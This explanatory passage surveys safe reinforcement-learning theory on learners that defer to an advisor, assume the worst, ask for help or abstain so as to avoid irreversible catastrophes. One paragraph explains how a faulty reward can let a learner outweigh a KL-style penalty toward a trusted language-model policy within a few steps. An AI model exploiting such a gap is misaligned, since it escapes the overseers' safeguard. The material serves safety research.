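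The advisor must also be sane in every state, including any the learner reaches before delegating. A good driver may not know how to handle a car already skidding on ice. Cruz and colleagues' specialist robot had a similar weakness, since it had never visited some of the states in which its learners needed advice.

The other strong assumption is that one of the learner's hypotheses accurately describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which one is right, but it can't treat the advisor as a complete black box. If none of the hypotheses is accurate, those that remain may all imply that a fatal action is safe. If the advisor does something that has zero probability under every remaining hypothesis, the update divides by zero, and the algorithm doesn't specify what the learner should do next.

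### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows for infinitely many hypotheses and for environments in which no state ever recurs. Its learner keeps the most likely environments until they account for a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case value across them. This learner avoids anything new, so it leaves exploration to an advisor (the paper's "mentor"). It is more likely to defer when its beliefs suggest that the advisor could earn much more than its own worst-case value. It always defers if that value is zero for every policy.

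This pessimism protects the learner from disasters that nobody has described to it. Take any event that has never happened, such as an explosion, and imagine an environment exactly like the real one except that all rewards are zero after the event. Experience can't distinguish the two until the event happens. As long as the imagined environment is among those the learner has kept, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner does something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most

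(1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that the learner initially gave to the imagined environment. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a useless limit of 50, but a β of 0.99999 gives 1%. The result covers any event that the learner's models are complex enough to detect.

The theorem limits only what the learner does, so the advisor must not cause the disaster either. Otherwise, Cohen and Hutter assume only that the advisor's policy is among those the learner considers, so the advisor need not be skilled. They prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as its advisor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The learner can also do better. In one of their examples, the advisor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, and the learner ends up choosing the better one more than half the time. But the proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the calculations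 are intractable except for very simple sets of environments.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's learner, Mentee, has a similar guarantee but defers to its advisor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In a small simulated environment with a weak advisor, it outperformed both the advisor and learners that explored on their own.

In shared control, where the advisor can veto dangerous actions, learners had fewer crashes during training but still had some. Deferring to the advisor has an advantage over vetoes. A person might never carry out a complicated plan that ends in disaster, because it would not occur to them, but they might fail to recognise the danger when a learner carries it out.

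A less demanding safeguard is to penalise the learner for departing from a trusted policy, as developers do with language models. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is unreliable when the policy is only a learned prediction of what someone trustworthy would do. Part of the problem is that the penalty can be too small. If the prediction gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.1%, a penalty of the usual form subtracts log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the learner's reward once. If a faulty reward then adds 1 extra on every later step, the learner makes up the loss in seven steps.

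### Asking about unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) limit how many questions a learner needs to ask by assuming that it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. The learner tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one on each step. A 99.9% chance per step leaves only a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. The total error therefore has to approach zero, whereas ordinary regret guarantees only require the average error per step to do so.

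Suppose that when the learner in situation x copies what the advisor did in a similar situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant. This assumption doesn't ensure that the learner can avoid catastrophe while asking about only a vanishing share of situations. In the paper's counterexample, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. The advisor is always right, but a learner that asks about so few situations has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a very small risk, and over a long enough run these risks make catastrophe almost certain.

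Even a perfect advisor is no use if the learner cannot find a pattern in its behaviour. The learner succeeds if the advisor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn under the standard theory of online prediction. The learner predicts the advisor's action from earlier answers. It acts on the prediction if it has seen the advisor take the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise it asks. As runs get longer, the learner's extra risk compared with the advisor and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

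*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to learners that must also earn reward in environments with traps. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Making the run 100 times as long raises the bound about 32-fold for n = 1 and 81-fold for n = 10. With ten dimensions, the learner may therefore ask almost as often per step in the longer run as in the shorter one. Kosoy's bound grows much more slowly, but it depends on a finite list of hypotheses.

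| | Advisor's safety | Advisor's skill | What the learner must have | Eventual performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap | Sometimes takes an optimal action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Near the optimum |
| Cohen and Hutter | Must not cause the disaster itself | No minimum | A set of possible environments and advisor policies that includes the real ones | At least the advisor's |
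| Plaut and colleagues | No minimum, but the learner inherits the advisor's risks | No minimum | A simple class of policies that includes the advisor's, and a measure of similarity | Near the advisor's |

Kosoy's learner can surpass its advisor because it sees the rewards. In the work by Plaut and colleagues, the learner sees only the advisor's answers, so it can't tell which of them are poor. Its guarantee also only compares it with the advisor, so if the advisor drives off a cliff, a learner that does the same has no regret. The 2024 paper therefore recommends an advisor that is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to abandon an application that has no such advisor. The proofs also assume that the learner can perfectly measure how similar two situations are, but reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem.

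### A safe action instead of an advisor

A learner sometimes does not need an advisor if it always has a harmless action. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. If L is 1 and the policy earns 0.5 in a familiar situation, it must earn at least 0.2 in a situation 0.3 away, so the learner can safely try it there.

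If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the learner's average regret approaches zero, provided some situations are close enough to familiar ones for the learner to explore safely. If every situation is far from anything familiar, following the policy could be disastrous, while abstaining could mean giving up a reward of 1 every time. This is the same dilemma as in Kosoy's two environments, and no algorithm can guarantee a good result.
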